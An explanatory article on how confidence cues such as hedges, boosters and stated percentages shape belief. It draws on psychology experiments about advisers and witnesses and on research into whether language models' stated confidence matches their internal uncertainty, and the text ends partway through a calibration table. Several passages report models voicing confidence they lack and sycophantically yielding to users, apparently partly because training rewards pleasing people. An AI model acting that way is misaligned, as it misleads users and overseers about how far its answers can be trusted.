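# Confidence cues and the spread of misinformation between people and AI systems

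## What confidence cues are and how they carry information

A confidence cue is any feature of a message that signals how sure its source is. It can be a stated percentage, a word like "definitely", a phrase like "I think", or simply the lack of any qualification. Here is one false claim with three different cues (the capital of Australia is Canberra):

- "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but I'm not sure."
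- "The capital of Australia is Sydney."
- "The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney."

Anyone who believes any of these ends up with the same false belief. Only the certainty on show changes from line to line, and a listener who knows little about Australia may shrug off the tentative wording yet repeat the firm one to somebody else. People respond to such cues, and so do language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. That makes the cues one of the routes by which misinformation spreads. (Misinformation here means false content that gets believed, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.)

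Hedges are words or phrases that lower expressed certainty, such as "I think" and "I'm not sure". Boosters, such as "definitely", raise it. A claim with neither is a plain assertion. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models put uncertainty into words, uses the term "strengthener" for a booster.

Unlike these cues, which others can observe, credence is private. It is how probable a person or model takes a claim to be, whatever they say aloud. Philosophers write it as a number from 0 to 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, for example, a person who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Someone who says "definitely" may have a credence of 0.99, or may have a credence of 0.6 and want to win the argument.

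### Same content, different commitment

Philosophers since Gottlob Frege have often split an assertion into its content (the proposition put forward) and its force (the way the speaker commits to it). Benton and van Elswyk (2020) use this distinction in *Hedged Assertion* to explain hedges. "Jane left the party" and "Jane left the party, I think" present the same proposition, but the speaker takes less responsibility for it in the second. Some hedges do this by reporting a weak attitude ("I believe", "I suspect"). Others point to a kind of evidence people usually consider unreliable ("reportedly", "apparently", "perhaps").

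The same word can hedge the answer to one question and not to another. If somebody asks who left the party, "Jane probably left the party" is a hedged claim about Jane. If somebody asks who *probably* left, the same sentence is an unhedged claim about a probability, so the right way to dispute it is to argue about the odds.

Readers usually take a plain assertion as confident, even though it contains no explicit cue. Benton and van Elswyk offer a reason. "Jane left the party, I believe, but I don't know that she did" is an acceptable sentence, while "Jane left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds nearly self-contradictory. They conclude that the standard for asserting something outright is knowing it, so a speaker who drops the hedge comes across as someone who knows. Rival accounts require only belief or reasonable belief, but on those accounts too, the listener can still learn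 something from the missing hedge. Accordingly, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, count "no hedge" as a marker in its own right when they analyse what models write.

The simplest way to measure cues is with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts "might", "perhaps", "seems" and "unclear" among its hedges and "clearly", "obviously" and "undoubtedly" among its boosters. It ignores a match if a word like "not" or "never" appears in the three words before it, so that "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. Another method is to have a language model rate how assertive a whole statement sounds. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1 and tells the model, for instance, that "almost certain" is more assertive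 than "very good chance".

Confidence words don't have fixed meanings, though. Ulmer and colleagues report studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take "possible" to mean something likelier when the stakes are higher, as when it refers to deafness rather than insomnia, even if both conditions are equally common. Percentages can be imprecise too, because speakers round them, and "65%" often means "around 65%". Hyland (1998), in *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge*, examined 56 research papers from eight disciplines and found that the use of hedges and boosters varied widely between disciplines. A "may" that is merely polite in one field might therefore read as real doubt in another.

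### What a confidence cue is not

Confident messages tend to have other persuasive features that are easily confused with confidence. "As a geography teacher, I can tell you it's Sydney" includes a claim to expertise. "It's Sydney, because that's where the parliament sits" offers supporting evidence, although the evidence is false. A smooth, well-organised paragraph about Sydney has fluency, which is how easily the text reads. None of these features states how sure the speaker is, since a speaker can hedge despite having expertise or say "definitely" without giving any reasons.

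Unlike evidence, a confidence cue gives the listener nothing to check, so its value depends entirely on the speaker's reliability. If the speaker offers evidence, such as where the Australian parliament sits, the listener can check it without trusting the speaker.

Recent experiments on language models separate these features. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) sorts the ways a user can word an opinion into eight dimensions, including confidence, expertise, external sources and social pressure. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) compares the effects of some of them, using a note that pushes a model towards a wrong answer. Assertive rather than hedged wording raised the model's error rate by 16 percentage points when the note stood alone and by 27 when it came with a false rationale. Signing the note with an authority's name rather than another participant's raised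 it by about 10 and 25 points in the same two conditions. These figures come from one model in one language, but they show that assertive wording can increase errors even when the source and the reasons stay the same.

Fluency is harder to isolate. The closest evidence is about length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found, in an experiment with now-outdated models, that longer explanations made people trust an answer more even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

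### What a cue is worth

How far should a listener move on hearing "definitely"? That depends on how often this speaker says "definitely" and turns out to be wrong. The quantity that settles it is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* defines it, for evidence in general, as how much more likely the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if a competing one is. For a confidence cue that becomes:

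likelihood ratio = (share of true claims that come with the cue) ÷ (share of false claims that come with the cue)

Bayes' theorem then gives the size of the move:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% means odds of 1, and odds of 6 mean a credence of 6/7, or about 86%.

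A careful speaker might sound sure on 90% of her true claims and 15% of her false ones. She is then 6 times as likely to sound sure when a claim is true (0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6), so a listener who gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 86% when she sounds sure. If a bluffer also sounds sure on 90% of his true claims, but on 60% of his false ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the same listener should only go up to 60%. If someone sounds sure every time, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 50%. How much a listener can learn from a word like "definitely" therefore depends on how much less often the speaker uses it when a claim is false.

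The same arithmetic applies to hedges. The careful speaker hedges on 10% of true claims and 85% of false ones, so her hedge lowers the listener's estimate that the claim is true from 50% to about 11%. The bluffer hedges on 10% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a ratio of 0.25, so his hedge lowers it to 20%. His hedge therefore moves the estimate by 30 points, while his confidence raises it by only 10, which is why hesitation from someone who is nearly always sure deserves attention.

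How much the listener should believe a claim also depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. If the listener gives an odd claim only a 1% chance, a ratio of 6 raises that to about 6%, so the listener should still disbelieve it even when the careful speaker says "definitely".

Ratios from separate sources multiply only if the sources are independent. If two careful speakers each looked the matter up and both sound sure, their combined ratio is 36, which takes a listener from 50% to 97%. If one is repeating the other in the same tone, the second "definitely" adds nothing, and the listener should still be at 86%. The listener may not be able to tell which situation they are in.

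Real cues can be much stronger than the ones in this example. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, reanalysed an online experiment in which 6,230 people saw a mock crime and then tried to pick out the culprit from photographs. Among witnesses who saw all the photographs at once, those who rated their confidence at 90 or more out of 100 picked the guilty suspect 414 times and an innocent suspect about 9 times. Those who rated it at 60 or less picked the guilty suspect 262 times and an innocent one about 65 times. (The innocent counts are estimated as one sixth of all picks from six-photo lineups that did not contain the culprit.) There were nearly equal numbers of lineups with and without the culprit, so a high-confidence identification of the suspect favoured guilt by roughly 46 to 1, and a low-confidence one still favoured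 it by roughly 4 to 1.

But those witnesses had fair lineups, gave their confidence immediately and had no obvious reason to bluff. Everyday listeners seldom know a speaker's ratio, so they fall back on the confidence heuristic, the habit of treating expressed confidence as a sign of accuracy. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that this habit makes sense only when speakers generally show confidence in proportion to what they know, and when speaker and listener want the same outcome. They give the counterexample of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car is good for five more years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but his interests differ, so his confidence shouldn't persuade anyone. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people also hedge to be polite and overstate their confidence to persuade. Either practice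 moves the ratio towards 1.

### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

A source's confidence can go wrong in several ways, and the later experiments make little sense without separate names for them.

Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often its claims at that confidence level are true. If a well-calibrated source makes a hundred claims with 45% confidence, about 45 of them are true. A standard summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A source that makes ten claims, all with 90% confidence, and is right about six of them has an error of 30 percentage points.

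Discrimination is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average. One common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

Faithfulness measures how well a model's expressed confidence matches its internal uncertainty, whether or not its claims are accurate. A firmly worded false answer is faithful if the model's internal confidence in it is high. The same test applies to people, who are faithful when they express as much confidence as they feel.

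Three imaginary quiz players show how these come apart. Each answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Player | Credence | Stated confidence | Calibrated | Discriminates | Faithful | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% on every answer | 60% on every answer | Yes | No | No | 0.24 |
| Ben | 80% on the six right answers, 30% on the four wrong ones | 99% on the right answers, 90% on the wrong ones | No | Yes | No | 0.32 |
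| Carla | 90% on every answer | 90% on every answer | No | No | Yes | 0.33 |

Ana's numbers match her overall accuracy, but they don't help a listener decide which of her answers to doubt. Her "60%" has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning she is as likely to say it when she is wrong as when she is right. Ben's numbers are far too high, but a listener who has worked out that "90%" marks his wrong answers can sort every answer correctly. A listener who takes his numbers at face value will believe four false things. Good discrimination means that a speaker's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and calibration determines whether a new listener can use the stated numbers without first learning how that speaker uses them.

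The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Carla, who states 90% each time, scores (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33. Ana, who states 60%, scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24. Ana does better than Carla, but only slightly better than a player who said "50%" to everything, who would score 0.25. Discrimination improves the score more. Ben would have scored 0.06 if he had stated his credences.

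The Brier score is also attractive for training because a source minimizes its expected score by stating exactly what it believes. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in an answer expects a score of 0.24 if they say "60%" and 0.33 if they say "90%", and every number other than 60% gives a higher expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

### How language models produce and take in cues

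A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The first stage of training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that came next in a very large body of writing.

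Language models learn hedges and boosters from training text, as they do any other tokens. In that text, these words reflect how sure the human writers were, or wanted to seem, and nothing at this stage of training ties them to the model's own chance of being right. The same is true of percentages. Ulmer and colleagues counted number words in several kinds of text and found that "100" was very common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people expressing absolute certainty. They argue that patterns like this bias the confidence that models state.

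After a language model has learned to predict text, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by training it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second program (a reward model) learns to predict which answers they like, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. If the people comparing answers prefer a confident tone, the model learns one, and there is evidence that they did. Readers usually take plain statements as confident, and according to Ulmer and colleagues, Zhou and co-workers found in 2024 that reward models scored plain statements above boosted ones and gave hedged statements negative scores.

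A model's verbalized confidence, which it states in its output in numbers or words, may not match its internal uncertainty, which researchers have to estimate. Steyvers and colleagues use token probabilities, measuring how much probability the model gives to A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice question. Liu and Cohan sample additional answers to the same question and count how many contradict the original, so if three in ten do, the internal confidence is 0.7. Both measures are proxies for the model's degree of belief, and they can differ from each other.

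The only input a model can use is the text in its context window, the tokens it processes at one time. That text may include the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, web pages from a search and the output of other models. Markers show where each part begins and who supplied it, but they are tokens too, and the model processes everything as one sequence. When a user types "the capital of Australia is definitely Sydney", the next-token probabilities depend partly on that sentence, and "Sydney" may become a more likely answer. This is in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer based on information in the prompt or conversation. The weights don't change, so the effect doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the system has saved the claim or a developer later trains on the text.

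### Directions of travel

A false claim can pass from person to model, from model to person, or from model to model.

When a claim passes from a person to a model, it arrives in a user's message or a retrieved document. The model has learned from human writing what the word "definitely" tends to accompany, but it usually has no information about the user's track record, like a listener who has never met the speaker.

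People reading a chatbot's answer interpret its tone using habits they formed with other people. Among people, a firm tone often reflects knowledge. A chatbot's tone reflects its training text and the preferences of the people who graded its answers, so readers may badly misjudge how much to trust a confident answer.

Information passes between models when one system's output enters another's context window, for instance when one AI agent sends a summary to the next. The receiving model may get only the final wording, with no sign that an earlier version included "I think".

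These routes also connect, so a user's mistake can end up in a chatbot's answer, then in an article, then in the search results that another model reads. The independence condition from the likelihood-ratio arithmetic then becomes hard to meet, because many people consult the same few models. Two friends who both sound sure that Sydney is Australia's capital look like two sources, but they may have asked the same chatbot.

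## Why people believe confident speakers

The confidence heuristic helps listeners when confident speakers know more than the listeners do, but misleads them when the speakers are bluffing. Psychologists have studied both situations, mostly with fictional advisers, mock witnesses and pairs of students.

### A preference for the surer adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who each judged how likely a series of stocks were to rise. One adviser made moderate judgments and was reasonably well calibrated, while the other made more extreme judgments and was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds of them would rather have hired him, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident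 financial advisors*.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes two advisers, one moderate and one extreme, who leaned the same way on each stock and were right about 18 out of 24. The extreme adviser was 15 percentage points more confident, so if the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme one gave it 80%. Although their records were the same, students thought the extreme adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought he had made more correct forecasts.

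Students may have missed the extreme adviser's overconfidence, despite 24 rounds of feedback, partly because the extreme forecasts were closer to the outcome more often. Suppose the moderate adviser put 75% on every forecast and the extreme one put 90%. The extreme adviser then came closer on the 18 stocks both got right, and the moderate adviser came closer on the 6 both got wrong, so a student comparing them stock by stock would favour the extreme adviser. The Brier score, which penalises large misses heavily, puts the moderate adviser ahead, but only by 0.19 to 0.21, where lower is better. Price and Stone allowed that students may simply have found the extreme forecasts easier to tell apart. Sah and colleagues add that the students don't seem to have had any money at stake in their choice of adviser, so they had little reason to keep careful track.

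### When the confident speaker knows more

Those students gained nothing by favouring the more confident adviser. Pulford and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which one person knows more than the other. They wanted to test whether better knowledge makes people more confident, and whether that confidence then makes them more persuasive.

In the first experiment, 56 undergraduates worked in pairs. Both partners had the same nine photographs of suspects, and each had a composite portrait of the culprit, like those police make from a witness's description. On the key trials, one partner's composite closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none of them. The partners took turns having the better composite. They could talk for up to two minutes but couldn't show each other their composites. Then each chose a face. Each partner earned 40p if both chose the culprit,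 20p if they agreed on an innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

The second experiment replaced the faces with geometric shapes, which participants had to match for size. The third used the shapes again, with some pairs talking face to face and others typing in a messaging program.

| Experiment | Pairs | Better-informed partner prevailed | Less-informed partner prevailed | No agreement | Confidence with good evidence | Confidence with poor evidence |
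|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faces) | 28 | 61% | 32% | 7% | 70 | 57 |
| 2 (shapes) | 41 | 86% | 8% | 6% | 84 | 68 |
| 3 (shapes, in person or by message) | 39 | 85% | 10% | 6% | 82 | 71 |

Discussion helped badly informed people far more than it hurt well-informed people. In a pilot study for the first experiment, people with a poor composite picked the culprit 7% of the time when working alone and 60% of the time after a discussion with a better-informed partner. For people with a good composite, the rate fell from 73% alone to 66% after a discussion.

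In all three experiments by Pulford and colleagues, better evidence made people both more confident and more persuasive. The paper concludes that all three confirmed the full chain from evidence to confidence to persuasion, but it is less clear that confidence made people persuasive. Participants rated their confidence only after the discussion, when winning or losing the argument could already have changed it. The paper also reports no statistical test of whether confidence accounts for the link between evidence and persuasion. And because a wrong answer still paid 20p if both partners gave it, anyone without a view had a reason to go along with a partner who had one, so some participants may have agreed to an answer without much believing it.

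In the transcripts, pairs looking at faces spent much of their time comparing details such as ears and earrings, so they were exchanging reasons as well as confidence. With shapes there was little to describe, the conversations were much shorter, and the better-informed partner won far more often. In a typical exchange, one partner asked "A?", the other answered "A" and the first said "Yeah". People with good evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials in the third experiment, and those who suggested answers first more often also won more often, even when their evidence was poor. Answering quickly may therefore itself have been a confidence cue.

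Pulford and colleagues expected pairs to do worse by text, without faces or voices. They found no significant difference, but with only 39 pairs they could have missed a modest one. In the third experiment, participants who scored high on dominance and low on openness were more persuasive than others when their evidence was poor.

### When overconfidence comes to light

According to the calibration hypothesis, a rival to the confidence heuristic, confidence helps a speaker only until listeners find out it was misplaced. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this on mock jurors in two experiments, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes both experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*.

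In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either completely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness mistakenly said a thief had left an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony didn't contain the error, but less credible when it did. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when an uncertain prosecution witness had made the error as when a confident one had not.

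In the second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants believed the confident witness at first, but switched to the uncertain one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. These mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so participants must have been drawing a general conclusion about how far to trust each witness's certainty.

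MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) propose in *The benefits of knowing what you know* that listeners with nothing else to go on assume a speaker's confidence is a valid sign of being right. On this account, once an error lets listeners compare the speaker's confidence with the facts, they rely on that comparison instead.

Listeners also seem to care whether speakers had good grounds for their confidence. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin whom the witness had no reason to know about. Another witness confidently identifies the right passenger, but security footage shows that he could only have seen the back of the man's head. In their experiments, strong evidence restored trust in a confident speaker who had been wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust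 in one who had been right.

All of these experimenters told participants about the error. Sah and colleagues examined what happens when people have to find out for themselves, as they often do in ordinary life.

Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. After each first guess, a fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, named a ten-pound range and stated a confidence level. Participants could then revise their guess, and more accurate guesses gave them a better chance of a $100 prize. Confident advisers stated 95% confidence on average, and hesitant ones 30%. Half of each type were right five times in a row, and the other half were wrong five times in a row.

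The researchers measured persuasion by how far people moved:

persuasion = (distance from first guess to final guess) ÷ (distance from first guess to the adviser's figure)

Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 164 would score 0.7.

The first study, with 184 participants, gave everyone free feedback on the first five photographs. For the next five, the adviser stated no confidence level and participants got no feedback. Participants rated confident advisers as less credible than hesitant ones when the advisers had been wrong (2.23 against 2.84) and more credible when they had been right (4.00 against 3.67), as the calibration hypothesis predicts. On the last five photographs, participants moved their guesses further towards advisers who had been accurate than towards those who had been inaccurate (0.84 against 0.54), but the adviser's earlier confidence made no significant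 difference. The results for the first five photographs were much the same. The overconfident adviser therefore lost his reputation and his advantage over the hesitant adviser once feedback exposed his errors. People still moved about halfway towards an adviser they had just seen miss five times, perhaps because the full-body picture still seemed useful.

In a second study with 377 participants, some got feedback for free, some got none, and some could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket, half of what a perfect guess earned. The figures below are persuasion scores.

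| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |

Without feedback, participants moved their answers nearly all the way to the confident adviser's figure, whether it was right or wrong. They rated confident, accurate advisers 3.54 for credibility, while participants who could see that the advice was right rated them 4.41. But both groups followed the advice equally closely.

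People who could buy feedback on their advisers took up only about 22% of the offers. Out of five chances, they bought it an average of 0.63 times for a confident adviser and 1.58 times for a hesitant one. Those who never bought feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.42 towards hesitant ones, while buyers moved almost equally towards both (0.67 and 0.68). Buyers chose to buy, so they may have been warier to begin with, and the comparison can't show that the feedback itself stopped them from relying on confidence.

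People sometimes keep favoring a confident speaker even after learning that the speaker performed poorly. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues asked participants to compare a confident and a cautious person as possible collaborators or advisers, then revealed how each had performed. Participants initially preferred the confident person. After learning of the poor performance, they turned against confident people who had put their confidence into words, but still preferred those who had shown it only through manner, such as posture or tone of voice, to the cautious person.

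The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability. People can quote "I'm certain" back to a speaker later, but they can't say whether a loud voice meant 60% or 95%. When the researchers clearly tied a confident manner to a specific claim that could be proved false, the manner became a liability too. That helps explain why earlier studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), which relied mostly on manner, found that overconfident people kept their status even after their overconfidence was exposed.

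### What could keep confidence honest

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, suggest that speakers who express confidence commit themselves to their message, and that their reputation suffers if it turns out to be unreliable. This risk gives listeners a reason to believe them. It could also explain why people sometimes hedge, even if sounding sure is more persuasive.

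This account predicts that a speaker people believe because of his confidence will lose more trust when he is wrong than one they believe for another reason. The calibration hypothesis doesn't obviously predict this. In the first three of four experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident sender and were more likely to follow the confident one. After the advice proved bad, they trusted the unconfident sender more. In the third and fourth experiments, participants also followed advice from people who seemed competent, and when it failed, the competent sender lost less trust than the confident sender did.

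Pozzi and Mazzarella treat trust in confident speakers as part of what Sperber and colleagues (2010) call epistemic vigilance, a set of mental abilities that lets people gain from communication without believing everything they hear. Vigilant listeners pay attention to a speaker's past accuracy, expertise and goodwill, and to how firmly the speaker commits to a claim. On this view, commitment lets speakers with good evidence win belief by taking a risk that others would avoid, and it gives listeners claims that are more often true.

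The case for trusting confident speakers can then be set out as an argument:

1. People can tell, better than chance, when they are likely to be right.
2. A speaker who sounds sure and turns out to be wrong pays for it.
3. Because of that cost, speakers sound sure mainly when their credence is high.
4. A confident claim is therefore more likely to be true than a hesitant one, other things being equal, and a listener who can't check it does well to lean towards it.

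A speaker who loses nothing by being wrong has no reason to save a confident tone for claims that deserve it. If all such speakers sound sure all the time, a confident tone is equally likely with true and false claims, and listeners learn nothing from it. The owner of an anonymous account is close to this position because they can abandon the account. So is a chatbot, which loses nothing itself when a user acts on a wrong answer, although its developer may lose a customer.

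A small calculation shows how the cost does its work. Suppose that a speaker gains 1 unit by sounding sure rather than hedging, because more people believe the claim, and loses 5 units if somebody discovers that it was false. If listeners check every claim, sounding sure is worthwhile only when the speaker's credence is above 80%, since at that point there is a one-in-five chance of losing 5. More generally, it pays to sound sure when

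credence > 1 − gain ÷ (penalty × chance of a check)

If listeners check half of all claims, the threshold drops to 60%. If they check one in five, it drops to zero, and speakers gain by sounding sure about anything. A harsh penalty therefore achieves little if hardly anyone checks. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, people bought feedback on confident advisers about 13% of the time. At that rate, the penalty would have to be roughly 40 times the gain to restore the 80% threshold. Real checking rates will differ from those in a laboratory game with lottery tickets, but the finding that people check confident speakers less than hesitant ones counts against premise 3, because it weakens the deterrent for the speakers it is meant to restrain.

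Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing and commits the sender to nothing. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same outcome. Pulford and colleagues paid both partners for reaching the right answer together, so a partner who bluffed would have hurt his own earnings. They report that Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed the confidence heuristic, showed mathematically that it lets people with common interests pool their knowledge efficiently. Shared interests can therefore support premise 3 in place of a penalty. But Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

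### Speakers who convince themselves

Penalties and shared interests influence what speakers choose to say, but they do little about a speaker who is sincerely mistaken, so premise 1 is weaker than it looks.

The pilot studies by Pulford and colleagues offer some support for the idea that confidence reflects knowledge. People working alone were 71% confident on average when they picked the culprit using a good composite, and 38% confident when they picked somebody else using a poor one. The support was weaker when the task was to choose a shape. With poor evidence, people chose the right shape 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, but still reported confidence of more than 70%. They were even slightly more confident when they were wrong (76%) than when they were right (72%). Confidence was higher with good evidence, reaching 88% when people chose correctly, but people with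 poor evidence greatly overestimated how much they knew.

Wanting to persuade others can make people more confident in themselves. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave people a demanding mental task, then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Before the persuading began, the researchers privately measured how well each person thought they had done. Those who expected to persuade others were significantly more confident, so their belief had changed as well as their tone. Van der Weele and Schwardmann report in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, an article about the research, that the higher confidence helped people persuade.

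An adviser who deliberately exaggerates knows he is taking a risk, and a big enough penalty might stop him. One who has talked himself into the claim expresses the confidence he feels, but because that confidence is badly calibrated, he sees little risk.

Other people can also inflate a sincere speaker's confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how this could happen in police work before investigators understood the dangers of mistaken identification. An officer might show a witness a lineup containing only suspects. The witness would hesitantly pick one, and the officer would call it clearly the right choice. The witness would be surer the next time they were asked, and at trial the jury would see an honest witness identify an innocent person with great confidence. The jury might never hear the witness's first, hesitant answer, which was more informative.

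In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza discuss Robert Trivers's 1976 theory that people evolved to deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. They object that it doesn't explain why anyone believes the deceivers, since listeners should have learned to discount sincerity if self-deception is so common. The University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* sets out an answer from Dawson and his fellow researcher, who compare overconfidence to a peacock's tail. Overconfident people take excessive risks and make poor decisions, and only able people can withstand the consequences for long, so their self-belief may reveal real ability. If that is right, premise 2 holds in a broader form, because people suffer when they act on their overconfidence, even if no listener ever catches them out. But this applies only when speakers bear the consequences themselves,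 unlike an adviser who risks only his clients' money.

### Listeners who discount confidence

Two lines of research suggest that a confident tone can put listeners off even before they have seen any errors, though one of the two has replicated poorly.

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) reported, from three experiments, that experts become more persuasive by admitting some doubt, while non-experts become more persuasive by sounding certain. They proposed that people take more interest in a message when the speaker's certainty doesn't fit his or her expertise. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the second experiment, which used a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants and didn't find the effect. Experts were, if anything, less persuasive when they expressed doubt, by 0.28 standard deviations. Certainty helped non-experts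 by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

In the replication, a certain tone alone raised persuasion by 0.18 standard deviations, averaged over experts and non-experts. This means a randomly chosen reader of the certain version would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the uncertain version about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if tone made no difference. Pulford and colleagues found large effects by giving one partner better evidence and paying both to agree, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of tone alone. Sah and colleagues did vary confidence alone, and without feedback they found a much bigger effect than in the restaurant experiment. But their advisers stated either 95% or 30% confidence, a very wide gap, and participants had little other information.

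A more promising exception depends on how listeners think. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert. The effect appeared with financial advice, product performance and sports results. It disappeared when the situation itself seemed highly certain, which suggests that reflective people object to certainty only when it exceeds what the subject allows.

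People who enjoy thinking are not necessarily less swayed by confidence. In their third experiment, Price and Stone found signs that people who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking, had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. Pulford and colleagues found no significant relation between the same trait and how persuasive or confident people were. The puzzles test whether people stop to question an appealing answer, which may be closer to what a listener has to do when a speaker sounds sure.

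Palmeira and Heath also found that listeners compare a speaker's forecasts with one another. Advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, and they could seem more expert even with lower average confidence, as long as they varied it more. This preference is sensible because confidence that never changes can't show which forecasts are more likely to be right. But varied confidence is informative only if it is higher for the forecasts that are more likely to be right. An adviser who picked confidence levels at random would also vary them, and a listener would need to see the outcomes to tell the difference.

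## How well language models' words match what they know

Researchers can check a language model's confidence more closely than a person's, because they can estimate its internal uncertainty as well as record its words. These measures often give different results for the same answer.

### Four signals from one question

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia and offers four options: A for Canberra, B for Sydney, C for Melbourne and D for Perth. The model answers B. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

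The researcher can start with the probabilities the model computed for its first token. It gave 33% to B, 24% to A, 2% to C and 1% to D, and the other 40% went to words like "The" that could have started a longer answer. Many researchers count only the valid letters, which raises B's probability to 33 ÷ 60, or 55%. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found that this choice changed the calibration error by 15 percentage points on average, and in one case from 89 points to 7. Companies often don't release token probabilities for their best models, so outsiders can't always use them.

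Next, the researcher asks the question 20 more times. Eleven replies give Sydney, seven give Canberra, and two discuss Australia without naming a city. If each unclear reply counts as half a match with the model's original answer, the match rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

The researcher then asks how likely the answer is to be right, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model replies "95". Some researchers ask for this number along with the answer. Others show the model its finished answer and ask for the probability that it is true, a method known as P(True).

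Finally, the researcher asks the question in an ordinary chat, and the model writes, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A second model rates how decisive that sentence sounds from 0 to 1 and gives it 1.0, because it contains no hedge.

Comparing the confidence users see with token probability and agreement between replies can help explain a confident error. Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes two possibilities: the model doesn't recognise that the answer is wrong, or it does in some sense but has been trained to please people. In this example, Canberra was a close second, so the model had plenty of doubt that it didn't express. If all 20 extra replies had been Sydney, it would have had little doubt to express.

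### When stated confidence runs too high

Karmakar and Chatterjee found a lot of unexpressed doubt in small models. They audited 15 open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, focusing on five, and varied the wording of the prompts. The gaps between the models' doubt and what they expressed were widest on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
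|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 49.7 points | 78.3 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 31.5 points | 67.3 points |
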